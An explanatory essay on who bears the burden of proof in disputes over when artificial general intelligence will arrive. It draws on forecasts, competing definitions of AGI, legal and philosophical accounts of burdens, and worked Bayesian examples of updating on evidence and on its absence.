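# The burden of proof in disputes over when general AI will arrive

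## What the two sides claim, and how degrees of belief are written

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Building one has long been the ultimate goal of many AI researchers. Researchers, forecasters and economists disagree about whether anyone will build one within a few years, within a few decades or at all.

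Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has described the older form of the dispute. One side argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and that preparations should start at once. The other side answered that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that attention belonged on present problems such as bias and surveillance. Even modest claims needed a long defense at the time. Toner recalls a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words arguing for a more than 10% chance of such AI by 2036. Expected timelines have since shortened, though not everywhere. One reader of her essay described a room full of computational physicists who laughed out loud when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs.

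In the exchange Toner describes, one side says there is a real chance that general AI will arrive soon, and the other replies that nobody has shown it. That reply doesn't contradict the claim or indicate how probable general AI is. Yet some people who give it conclude that general AI is not coming soon, and plan accordingly. Whether they are entitled to do so depends on who has to prove what when neither side has strong evidence, and that depends on exactly what each side is claiming.

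### Definition, date and strength

A timeline claim is a claim that general AI will or may exist by a certain date. It needs a date, a definition of general AI and a degree of confidence, but most people give only the date.

Someone may make a prediction that general AI will exist by 2030. Someone more cautious may make only a chance claim, that there is a credible chance of it, meaning a chance large enough to plan for. Or someone may make a bare possibility claim, that nobody can rule it out. In conversation, people tend to shorten all three to "AGI by 2030".

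In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI systems would come to resemble a new country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Amodei's statement is at most a chance claim about 2027 but a very confident prediction about 2030, so he would not yet be wrong if 2027 ended without such systems.

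The denials of these claims also differ, and the weaker the claim, the more its denial asserts. To deny the prediction is to say that general AI will not exist by 2030, which both someone who expects it in 2033 and someone who thinks the whole idea is confused can say. To deny the chance claim is to say that the chance of general AI by 2030 is too small to plan for. Arguing that it will probably take longer does not establish this, since there may still be a one in five chance that it arrives by then. To deny the possibility claim, one would need a reason why general AI by 2030 is out of the question.

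Some of the disagreement vanishes once people state the strength. Ord's own median, the year by which he thinks arrival as likely as not, is 2038, and he puts the chance within the next five years at about one in five. So he would reject a prediction for the early 2030s and accept the chance claim for the same date. He also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the much-read scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo then gave it a 27% chance by 2028, with a median of 2030. In other words, one of the most prominent advocates of short timelines thought at the time that the thing would probably not happen by 2028. (He has since moved, as will appear.)

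Both sides can abuse the distinction between the prediction and the possibility claim. A claimant can make the prediction, run into an objection, and fall back on the possibility claim, which hardly anyone denies. A sceptic can refute the prediction and then argue as though this had also refuted the possibility claim.

### What counts as general AI

The date and the strength mean little until AGI is defined. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected that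 Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% through the plain interface that every model gets, and 99.9% through one that let it use OpenAI's own features for keeping track of earlier work. With those features, it also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human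 can, and closed games with fixed rules sample only a small part of that. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and suspected that open-ended real-world tasks would cause plenty of trouble.

These people were judging the same scores by different standards. In March, Huang's standard had been the ability to create a billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, but he did not mention it in September. Marcus had drawn up ten tests with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, which include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. He thought Astra met one or two of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, instead scores ten broad cognitive abilities taken from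 the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* sets a more lenient standard. Its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, which hardly seems general.

"General AI will exist by 2030" is already true by Forrester's standard, so nobody has anything left to prove, but by the Marcus and Brundage list it is a substantial forecast that may well fail. A claimant can therefore win the argument by lowering the standard, and a sceptic can avoid ever losing it by raising the standard each time a system meets it. Giving no standard at all is even worse. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", and Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction has no definition, so nobody will know how to score it in a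 year's time. The objection has some force because Benaich does score his predictions, and he rated two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

None of this makes the term useless. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing into the cloud cannot name the step at which they entered it, but they were clearly below it in the morning and clearly inside it some hours later. Thinking of it as a single cloud helped them plan their route from the valley, but helps much less in the mist at its edge. Ord thinks AI has already reached that edge, so the term AGI is now less useful than it was.

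### Where forecasts stand

The prominent forecasts that put general AI soonest come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. At the start of the year, Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of nearly 2,000 contributors, gave a date several years later, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, gives the latest date of the three.

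| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher": automated researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| The same authors | November 2026 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
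| Metaculus, in TechBullion | Early 2026 | General AI as the site's question defines it | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | Better than a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

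The experts' median of 2050 in the last row assumes that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that general AI exists. Panel members gave a median chance of 80% that this would happen. Without that assumption, the chance that it happens by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, which puts the unconditional median some way after 2050. The 40% is approximate because the medians of a panel do not multiply exactly.

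Definitions do not explain the whole spread. Apart from the cost limit, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a higher bar than the Institute's, yet the AI Futures authors give it about an even chance before 2028. Timing accounts for part of the gap. The panel answered in the spring, while the AI Futures authors wrote days after METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of the pace of research at Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo still gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But people who read the study in the same fortnight disagreed about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that milestone in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under".

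The forecasts of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also show that people disagree about the world and not only about the definition of AGI, because he combines a demanding definition with an early date. In October he put AGI two to three years away, after saying five to ten years the previous December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity unaided.

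### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

Words like "likely" and "credible" are too loose for these disagreements, so forecasters and philosophers use numbers. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who makes a confident prediction has a credence close to 1. A chance claim can be reasonable at 0.2, or at 0.05 if enough is at stake. A possibility claim is so easy to make because it is true at anything above 0.

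A prior is the credence someone holds before taking into account the evidence under discussion; the posterior is the credence afterwards. What carries a person from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then:

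**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose Anna is walking home and thinks there is a 20% chance that her flatmate is in. Then she sees that the kitchen light is on. When the flatmate is in, the light is on 90% of the time; when she goes out, she forgets to switch it off 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Anna's prior odds were 1/4, so her posterior odds are 6/4, or 3 to 2, and her credence rises to 60%. A dark kitchen would also have been evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.85, or about 0.12, and would have lowered her credence to about 3%.

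Ben, who is walking with Anna, thinks the flatmate is away on holiday and gives only a 2% chance that she is in. He sees the same light and agrees with Anna that the ratio is 6. His odds go from 1/49 to 6/49, so his credence rises to about 11%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They still differ because they started with different credences, and a ratio of 6 was too small to bring those credences close together. A ratio of 1,000 would have raised both above 95%, while a ratio of 1 would have left both unchanged.

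The premise that neither side has strong evidence about general AI then means that what people have observed so far is not many times more probable if general AI arrives within a few years than if it does not, or vice versa. If that is right, people's degrees of belief will mostly stay close to where they started, and the dispute is over whose starting point needs defending.

Both sides can challenge the premise. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself. Several forecasters took this as strong evidence for an early date. Outsiders cannot properly check the finding because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important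 Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than the influential forecasts imply, citing figures on how OpenAI and Google use it internally. If either side is right about how strong its evidence is, the premise fails. The discussion of burdens and defaults below therefore uses it only as a working assumption, until it can be tested against the record of 2025 and 2026.

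## What a burden of proof is and who bears it

A party that bears the burden of proof must give reasons, and loses the point if those reasons fall short. The phrase comes from the courts. As Cargile recalls in *On the Burden of Proof*, it first referred to a judge's decision about which claims the court would accept as true, which ones needed proving, and which party had to prove them. People who argue about general AI use the same phrase, but nobody has the authority to decide who must prove what, so each side tends to tell the other what it must prove.

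### Burdens in court

Lawyers distinguish at least two burdens of proof, as Walton and Macagno explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on an issue. If a party fails, the judge can decide the issue against that party without asking the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury, or whoever else decides, by the end of the trial.

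Suppose Clara sues a builder because her roof leaks. If she offers no evidence that his work caused the leak, the judge can end the case there. If both offer evidence and the jury still can't tell what caused the leak, Clara loses, because she had the burden of persuasion from the start. The builder doesn't have to pay, even though he hasn't shown that his work was sound.

A burden of proof also comes with a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. In most American civil cases, the party with the burden needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a more convincing case than the other side's. A few kinds of civil case require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Saying "Clara has the burden of proof" is therefore incomplete without saying how much proof she needs. People arguing about AI often say who has the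 burden but rarely say how much proof is required.

The burden does not always fall on the accuser. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a section of an American book on the law of evidence, lists policy, the probabilities, and which party has the evidence as considerations in assigning it. Plaintiffs usually have to prove their claims, but courts do not usually make a party prove facts that only its opponent is in a position to know. Tax law often goes further. In New Zealand, as Dare and Kingsbury point out in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008), taxpayers have to prove their own taxable income because they keep the records. If they can't, the tax collector's figure stands.

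Courts need rules about the burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when they can't tell who is right. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), which discusses the work of the scholar Richard Gaskins, treats legal burdens as a way to make up for this uncertainty. People can go on disagreeing about when general AI will arrive without reaching a verdict, unless they have to decide what to do.

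### Burdens outside court

The English logician Richard Whately applied the idea of a burden of proof to argument in general in 1828. He called a position a presumption if it stands until someone gives enough reason against it. In a passage that Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster quote in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (2012), he said that a presumption in favor of a view does not mean that the view is probable. A defendant, for example, is presumed innocent when his trial begins even if everyone in the courtroom, including his own lawyer, thinks he is guilty. So if "no general AI by 2035" were a presumption in Whately's sense, we could not infer from that how likely it is.

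Later philosophers studied how burdens move during an argument. Nicholas Rescher distinguished the burden on whoever opens the case, which stays fixed, from the burden of answering the latest point, which passes back and forth. Walton, in *Burden of Proof*, similarly distinguished a global burden, which covers the whole discussion, from local burdens, which arise with particular claims and objections. Walton and Macagno add that the participants settle the global burden at the start by deciding who has to prove which thesis and to what standard.

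They also distinguish a dispute, in which both sides have a thesis, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only doubts it. Someone who says "general AI will not exist by 2035" is in a dispute and has a thesis to defend. If she says only "you haven't convinced me", she is in a dissent and has nothing to prove, but winning would show only that the other person's argument failed.

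All this works well enough when people agree on their roles in advance, but in arguments about general AI they rarely do, and often they haven't agreed on a definition either. Some philosophers think talk of burdens does not belong in such arguments. Keith Lehrer, whom Dare and Kingsbury quote, found arguments about where the burden lies generally unproductive and wanted to leave them to courts of law. Gaskins complained of an increasingly common style of argument, "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". The legal scholar R. J. Allen answered that this can be a fair way to argue in a trial, because the court has to decide without full knowledge and everyone knows the standard of proof beforehand. Neither condition holds in the dispute over general AI, where both sides can make the argument Gaskins described equally well.

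Dare and Kingsbury accept burdens of proof but think that unequal ones are exceptions. In their view, one side should have to offer more proof only if this serves the purpose of the discussion, and in the most familiar examples the main purpose is not to find the truth. The judge of a formal debate lets a factual error stand unless the other team spots it, because the contest is about debating skill. An Auckland court dismissed a cannabis possession charge against a campaigner, even though the police had found the drug in his pocket, because the search was illegal. A handyman wants proof that someone else's ladder is safe before he climbs it, and he will refuse even if nobody can show that it is dangerous, because he would much rather leave a gutter uncleaned than fall.

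When people do want to know what is true, demanding more proof from one side usually gets in the way. Dare and Kingsbury's example is the discovery that bacteria cause ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence for a bacterium, and the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's study for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. A controlled trial in 1988 clearly showed the role of the bacterium, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had made the acid theory their default and demanded too much evidence for the bacterial theory.

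The existing drugs were safe and usually worked, while the antibiotics had side effects. Dare and Kingsbury grant that the doctors may therefore have been justified in asking for more proof before changing the treatment. But the safety of the old drugs was not evidence that acid caused ulcers.

They also think that newcomers often face the same burden as defenders of an established theory, even when it looks heavier. The defender can point to evidence that other people gathered long ago, while the challenger has to gather new evidence. The established theory has this head start only if somebody really did that earlier work.

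The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reduce burdens of proof to probabilities and stakes. They argue that people in ordinary discussion often just want to raise or lower a degree of belief, which need not cross any threshold. Aijaz and colleagues report Hahn and Oaksford's view that there is little point in speaking of a burden unless there is a threshold of conviction above which someone should act. The threshold depends on what is at stake.

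A criminal trial shows how this works. Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing, and let p be a juror's credence that the accused is guilty. The expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) times the cost of convicting an innocent person. The expected cost of acquitting is p times the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which is when:

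**p > cost of a wrongful conviction / (cost of a wrongful conviction + cost of a wrongful acquittal)**

According to a legal saying, it is better that a hundred guilty people go free than that one innocent person goes to jail. If so, the wrongful conviction is 100 times as bad, and the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. In a civil case in which the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, which fits the preponderance standard. How much evidence it takes to reach the threshold depends on the prior:

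**required likelihood ratio = threshold odds / prior odds**

A threshold of 100/101 is odds of 100 to 1. To convict, a juror who starts at even odds needs evidence more than 100 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. A juror who starts at odds of 1 to 10 needs a ratio of more than 1,000. On this account, a burden of proof consists only of a prior, a threshold and the harms of error that set the threshold. Two people who have stated these can still disagree about them, but they gain nothing by also arguing over who has the burden. The account doesn't settle who should speak first.

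### "Whoever asserts must prove"

In debates about AI, people usually appeal to a simpler rule, that whoever asserts something must prove it. In January 2026, two commenters disagreed about who bears the burden under a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had argued that even a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within a decade would justify precautions. One, who does forecasting work, doubted that the burden fell on those who call the chance of general AI in the next decade non-negligible, because serious scientists are trying to build it and are making some progress. The other, an AI researcher, replied that the burden lies on the person making the claim, and that it is not enough for some smart people to believe it.

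But earlier in the exchange, the researcher had also claimed that the chance of superintelligence in any single decade was far below 1%, and that current language models were clearly not sufficient for general AI. If whoever makes a claim must prove it, the researcher has to prove both.

"General AI will not exist by 2035" is an assertion about the future, just as "general AI will exist by 2035" is. The "not" is only a matter of wording, because a sceptic can make the same claim affirmatively by saying "the world will get through 2035 without general AI". The person who expects general AI is then the one denying a claim. Likewise, with probabilities, the researcher asserted that the chance was far below 1%, and the forecaster denied it. A credence of 0.005 in general AI by 2035 is also a credence of 0.995 that the world will still be without it.

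The burden also can't depend on who started the argument. Dare and Kingsbury mention experiments by Jeremy Bailenson in which subjects tended to place the burden on whoever had started it, but object that a common belief about burdens can still be mistaken. It's also unclear who started this dispute. Chappell's post opened the exchange, but he wrote it in response to other philosophers' confident dismissals of AI risk.

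The rule also fails when a claim is obvious. If Anna says that dinosaurs are extinct and Ben disagrees, Ben should explain himself. Aijaz and colleagues make the same point with a similar example. Conversely, someone who never mentions a belief still needs a reason to hold it.

People who invoke the rule may mean only that one position is more plausible to begin with. Heck (2017) suggested that this is usually what they mean, in answer to a reader who asked how having the burden of proof differs from probably being wrong. That fits the researcher, who started from a very small prior, wanted evidence strong enough to overcome it, and added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But in that case the two disputants disagreed about the prior, and the researcher needed to defend it like anyone else.

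Other general rules are not much better. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* (2026) examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by degree of belief and by consequences, and concludes that none of them helps to resolve philosophical issues. Rules about form fail because claims can be reworded. A rule that burdened the less widely believed view would give different answers in different groups. The computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs would place the burden on the AI Futures authors, whose colleagues might well place it on the physicists. Consequences bear on what people should do, not on whether general AI will exist by 2035.

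### Justifying a credence and justifying an action

Much of this confusion disappears once people specify what the burden requires. Aijaz and colleagues distinguish having enough evidence for a view from presenting that evidence to other people. The amount of evidence needed also depends on whether someone wants to form a belief or act on it. A participant in the AI debate may therefore have to justify a credence, justify an action, or give reasons in a discussion, and meeting one of these burdens does not meet the others.

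Both sides of a dispute have an equal burden to justify their credences. Aijaz and colleagues argue that people who only want the truth should match their credence to the evidence, and that whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. So neither side can demand a stricter standard of the other. Someone who gives general AI by 2035 a credence of 0.3 needs a reason for that number, and so does someone who gives it 0.001.

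Neither commenter fully met this burden. The forecaster admitted having little evidence that general AI is fewer than 20 advances away, even if each is as large as the recent ones. The researcher gave reasons for doubt, such as that most of the ideas behind current systems are old and that the systems learn very inefficiently. These are decent reasons to think that general AI probably won't arrive within ten years, but the forecaster already strongly agreed with that. They were arguing about whether the chance was far below 1%, and showing that takes much stronger reasons than showing that something is unlikely.

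Justifying an action is different because the burden can be unequal. Walton and Macagno discuss an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in a property, and B does not. M will invest only if he learns that the property is profitable. If M remains in doubt, he keeps his money, and B gets what he wanted without saying anything. B has not shown that the property is a bad investment, and M doesn't have to believe that it is.

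The researcher also made an argument of this kind. Even if the chance of general AI within ten years were 1%, the researcher wrote, safety research would be a poor use of charitable money, because it already gets plenty of attention and cannot achieve much before the technology exists. Whether or not this argument is right, a donor could accept it and still think that general AI might come soon.

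The burden of justifying an action also depends on the action proposed. A person who wants the government to spend billions on preparing for general AI has to show that the preparation is worth the money. If a company wants to build a system that might endanger other people, the reasoning about the ladder implies that the company has to show the system is safe. A sceptic who says "nobody has shown that general AI is near" has at most answered the person who wants the billions, and the company still has to show that its system is safe.

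### Giving reasons in a discussion

An unequal burden of proof in a discussion can help even people who only want the truth, because it saves them effort. Aijaz and colleagues think of such burdens as rough guides to orderly conversation, like the habit of answering questions. A few of these guides still make sense in the dispute over general AI.

One rule for assigning the burden of proof is that whoever challenges something that everyone present has good grounds to accept should give their reasons first. An astronomer need not prove that the Earth is round each time she mentions it. The rule is sound, but it rarely settles disputes about general AI, because people disagree about what they already have good grounds to accept.

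A more useful rule is that whoever has evidence that others can't get should produce it, as the taxpayer does. The AI companies know far more than outsiders about how fast their own research is going, so it is reasonable to expect them, rather than a sceptic, to produce the figures. The companies also have a motive to exaggerate, as the researcher kept pointing out. Dare and Kingsbury describe a similar problem with used cars. The seller knows the car best but has a reason to hide its faults, so the law largely leaves it to the buyer to check. The sensible arrangement is for AI companies to open their records and for someone else to check them. METR attempted this in its study at Anthropic, though the redactions left outsiders unable to check METR's work.

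Another rule is that people who want to reach a shared view should each defend their claims when asked. This applies to "not before 2035" as much as to "by 2030". But sometimes there is little point in asking. The forecaster and the researcher disagreed about what the evidence meant, and the forecaster remarked that the researcher probably knew most of it already, so repeating it would not change anything.

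The best case for putting a heavier burden of proof on those who say that general AI is near is that claims are easy to make and hard to check. *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* shows that this complaint is old. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian thought that accusing was straightforward, while defending took a thousand stratagems. In 1845 the economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, and that he needed long, dry dissertations to show what was missing from it.

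A forecast can take much less work to make than to check. Nathan Benaich's prediction is just "AGI 2027", while METR's study of Anthropic alone took 11 weeks, and people still disagree about what it means. There is also no limit to the number of technologies that someone might predict for 2027. If making a forecast obliged other people to refute it, they could not keep up. So it is reasonable to ignore a forecast until the forecaster gives some reason to look into it.

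That reason can fall well short of proof. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that someone who makes an outrageous claim may only have to explain, for example, that it came from an expert, and that those who deny it then bear as much of the burden as those who assert it. The forecaster in the exchange argued similarly that more scepticism would be in order if nobody serious were working on a technology. But some of the world's largest companies, the forecaster said, say or hint that they are building general AI, and a Nobel-winning scientist in the field thinks they may well succeed. The researcher answered that the companies would say so whatever they believed. That is a good reason to give their statements little weight, but they are also spending enormous sums on the attempt, and some scientists who don't work for them take it seriously. This makes the forecasts worth examining, but it doesn't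 show that they are true.

The same argument applies to sceptics, since "not for decades" is as quick to say as "AGI 2027" and just as hard to check. Ignoring either claim only saves time. People would make unsupported forecasts like Benaich's whether or not general AI was near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing one gives a listener almost no reason to raise or lower her credence.

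## Whether "not soon" can be the default

A sceptic may reply that "general AI is not coming soon" needs no defense, because it stands until somebody shows otherwise. Spelling the argument out gives:

1. There is no good evidence that general AI will exist by year X.
2. We should treat a claim without good evidence as false.
3. So we should assume that general AI will not exist by year X.

Even if nobody has good evidence for an early date, it follows that general AI won't arrive soon only if we should treat claims without good evidence as false. That can't be right as a general rule. General AI will arrive by 2035, between 2036 and 2100, after 2100, or never. If nobody has good evidence for any of these four claims, we would have to treat them all as false under the rule, yet one of them must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) gives a simpler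 counterexample. Having no grounds for believing that a coin will come up heads next time is not a good reason to believe that it won't.

The sceptic could limit the rule to claims that something exists or will exist, which would exempt the claim that general AI will never arrive. Some atheists argue this way, treating the lack of good reasons to believe in God as a good reason to disbelieve. But we would have no evidence of some things even if they existed, such as intelligent life in a distant galaxy. A narrower rule avoids this objection: missing evidence counts against a claim if we would expect to have that evidence if the claim were true. So a sceptic who argues from a lack of evidence that general AI won't arrive by 2035 has to say what we would have seen by now if it were going to.

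### When missing evidence counts

Logicians call an inference from a lack of evidence an argument from ignorance. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note that it has been regarded as a fallacy since John Locke, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. An earlier paper, Oaksford and Hahn's *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), explained this by treating the argument as a matter of probability. On this account, some versions are legitimate and the textbook examples are merely weak.

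*Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings, 2020) gives an example of a legitimate argument from ignorance. A traveller who doesn't find York on a train timetable is right to conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable would have listed it. Cummings also discusses "There is no evidence that beef is unsafe", which health officials and governments have used to reassure the public. This premise strongly supports the conclusion that beef is safe if researchers have followed people who eat beef for long enough, but it gives very little support if the illness takes ten years to appear and they have looked for six months.

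The usual condition for a sound argument from ignorance, according to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, is that if the claim were true, people would know that it was. This is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to adjust a credence. It is enough that evidence would have been more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, set out the formula, which is Bayes' theorem with the missing evidence in place of the evidence:

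**posterior odds = prior odds × P(no evidence if the claim is true) / P(no evidence if the claim is false)**

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI will exist by 2035. If it will, she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would already see certain warning signs, such as AI systems that can hold an ordinary office job for months without help. If it won't, she puts the chance of seeing them at 20%, since AI could reach that point and then stall. She looks carefully and finds none.

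The probability of finding no signs is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Anna's prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18, and her credence falls from 10% to about 5%. This roughly halves her credence, but 5% may still be enough to plan for. If she had seen the signs, the ratio would have been 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and her credence would have risen to 25%.

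The more confidently she expected the signs, the further her credence falls. In the table, her prior is always 10% and the chance of signs if the claim is false is always 20%.

| Chance of signs by now if general AI is coming by 2035 | Likelihood ratio of seeing none | Anna's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% |

A sceptic who wants to get from 10% to below 1% therefore has to argue that the signs would almost certainly have appeared already. Whether they would have depends on how general AI would arrive, which people disagree about. Slow, steady progress should produce plenty of signs years in advance, but someone who thinks general AI will take one big discovery should expect few or none until shortly before it arrives, and so has learned little from not seeing any.

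The date matters too. If Anna had been asking about general AI by next year, a system that still couldn't do an ordinary office job would have been very strong evidence against it. The same failure is very weak evidence against general AI by 2060. A sceptic therefore can't treat evidence against an early date as equally strong evidence against a late one.

Anna must also have looked for evidence. If she hasn't, or has read only the headlines, she would probably have found nothing either way, so the ratio moves towards 1. The same goes for someone who tried an AI system two years ago, was unimpressed, and hasn't tried one since.

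Sometimes the missing evidence is something a person could have said and didn't. Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to judge imaginary politicians who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. When a politician who would have liked to say yes said nothing, participants became more inclined to think the reforms had failed. The effect was stronger if the politician was the finance minister than if he was a junior member of parliament, who might not know. It was also stronger if he ignored the question in parliament, where participants were told that lying was illegal, than if he ignored a journalist in the street.

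The reasoning people use in these experiments is sensible, and it also applies to AI companies. A company seeking investors would like to say that general AI is close. If it refuses to say so in a document where false statements carry a penalty, that is some evidence that its staff don't believe it. The inference is weaker if the company has another reason to keep quiet, such as hiding its methods from competitors. One difficulty with the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's study is that outsiders can't tell whether the missing figures were embarrassing or just useful to competitors.

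### Complete and incomplete lists

In computer science, a system that uses the closed-world assumption treats any statement it fails to prove as false. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* traces this assumption to Reiter's work on the logic of default reasoning. It amounts to assuming that the system would have found a proof if there were one. For example, if an airline's booking database has no flight from Cardiff to Oslo on Tuesday, the system shows customers that there is no such flight, rather than that the question is open.

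It is safe to conclude that an unlisted flight does not exist only because the airline enters every flight. If staff entered only the flights they remembered, an unlisted flight might still exist. So before treating "not listed" as "false", one has to know who made the list and whether they would have included the missing item.

Nobody has a complete list of the methods that could produce general AI by 2035. A sceptic who says "no known method will produce general AI by 2035, so it won't exist by then" treats today's published methods as if they were all that anyone will have by then. But companies do not publish everything they know, and researchers still have years to find new methods. The sceptic would also have to argue that a new method is unlikely to appear in that time, or that it would take too long to turn into a working system. Either may be true, but each is a forecast that needs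 its own supporting reasons.

People who expect general AI soon can make the same mistake by arguing that since nobody has found an obstacle that would stop progress, nothing will stop it. That conclusion follows only if every obstacle is already known, and there could be one that nobody will notice until the present methods run into it.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The best-known exchange about this kind of reasoning concerned whether AI might destroy humanity, and only indirectly when general AI would arrive. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press reprinted a version as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of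 the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism" in response to people who predict a high risk of extinction. He considered extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future that one might imagine, and thought society should go ahead with AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will turn out fine because it is completely uncertain, though complete uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome.

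Alexander's summary makes Cowen's position look weaker than it is. Cowen called AI a truly major technological advance, and in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predicted that it would bring on a crisis about what it is to be a person. Cowen also supported work on making AI systems safer and had funded some of it. Part of his case was that the long period of stability most Americans had lived through was ending anyway, so refusing AI would not keep things as they were.

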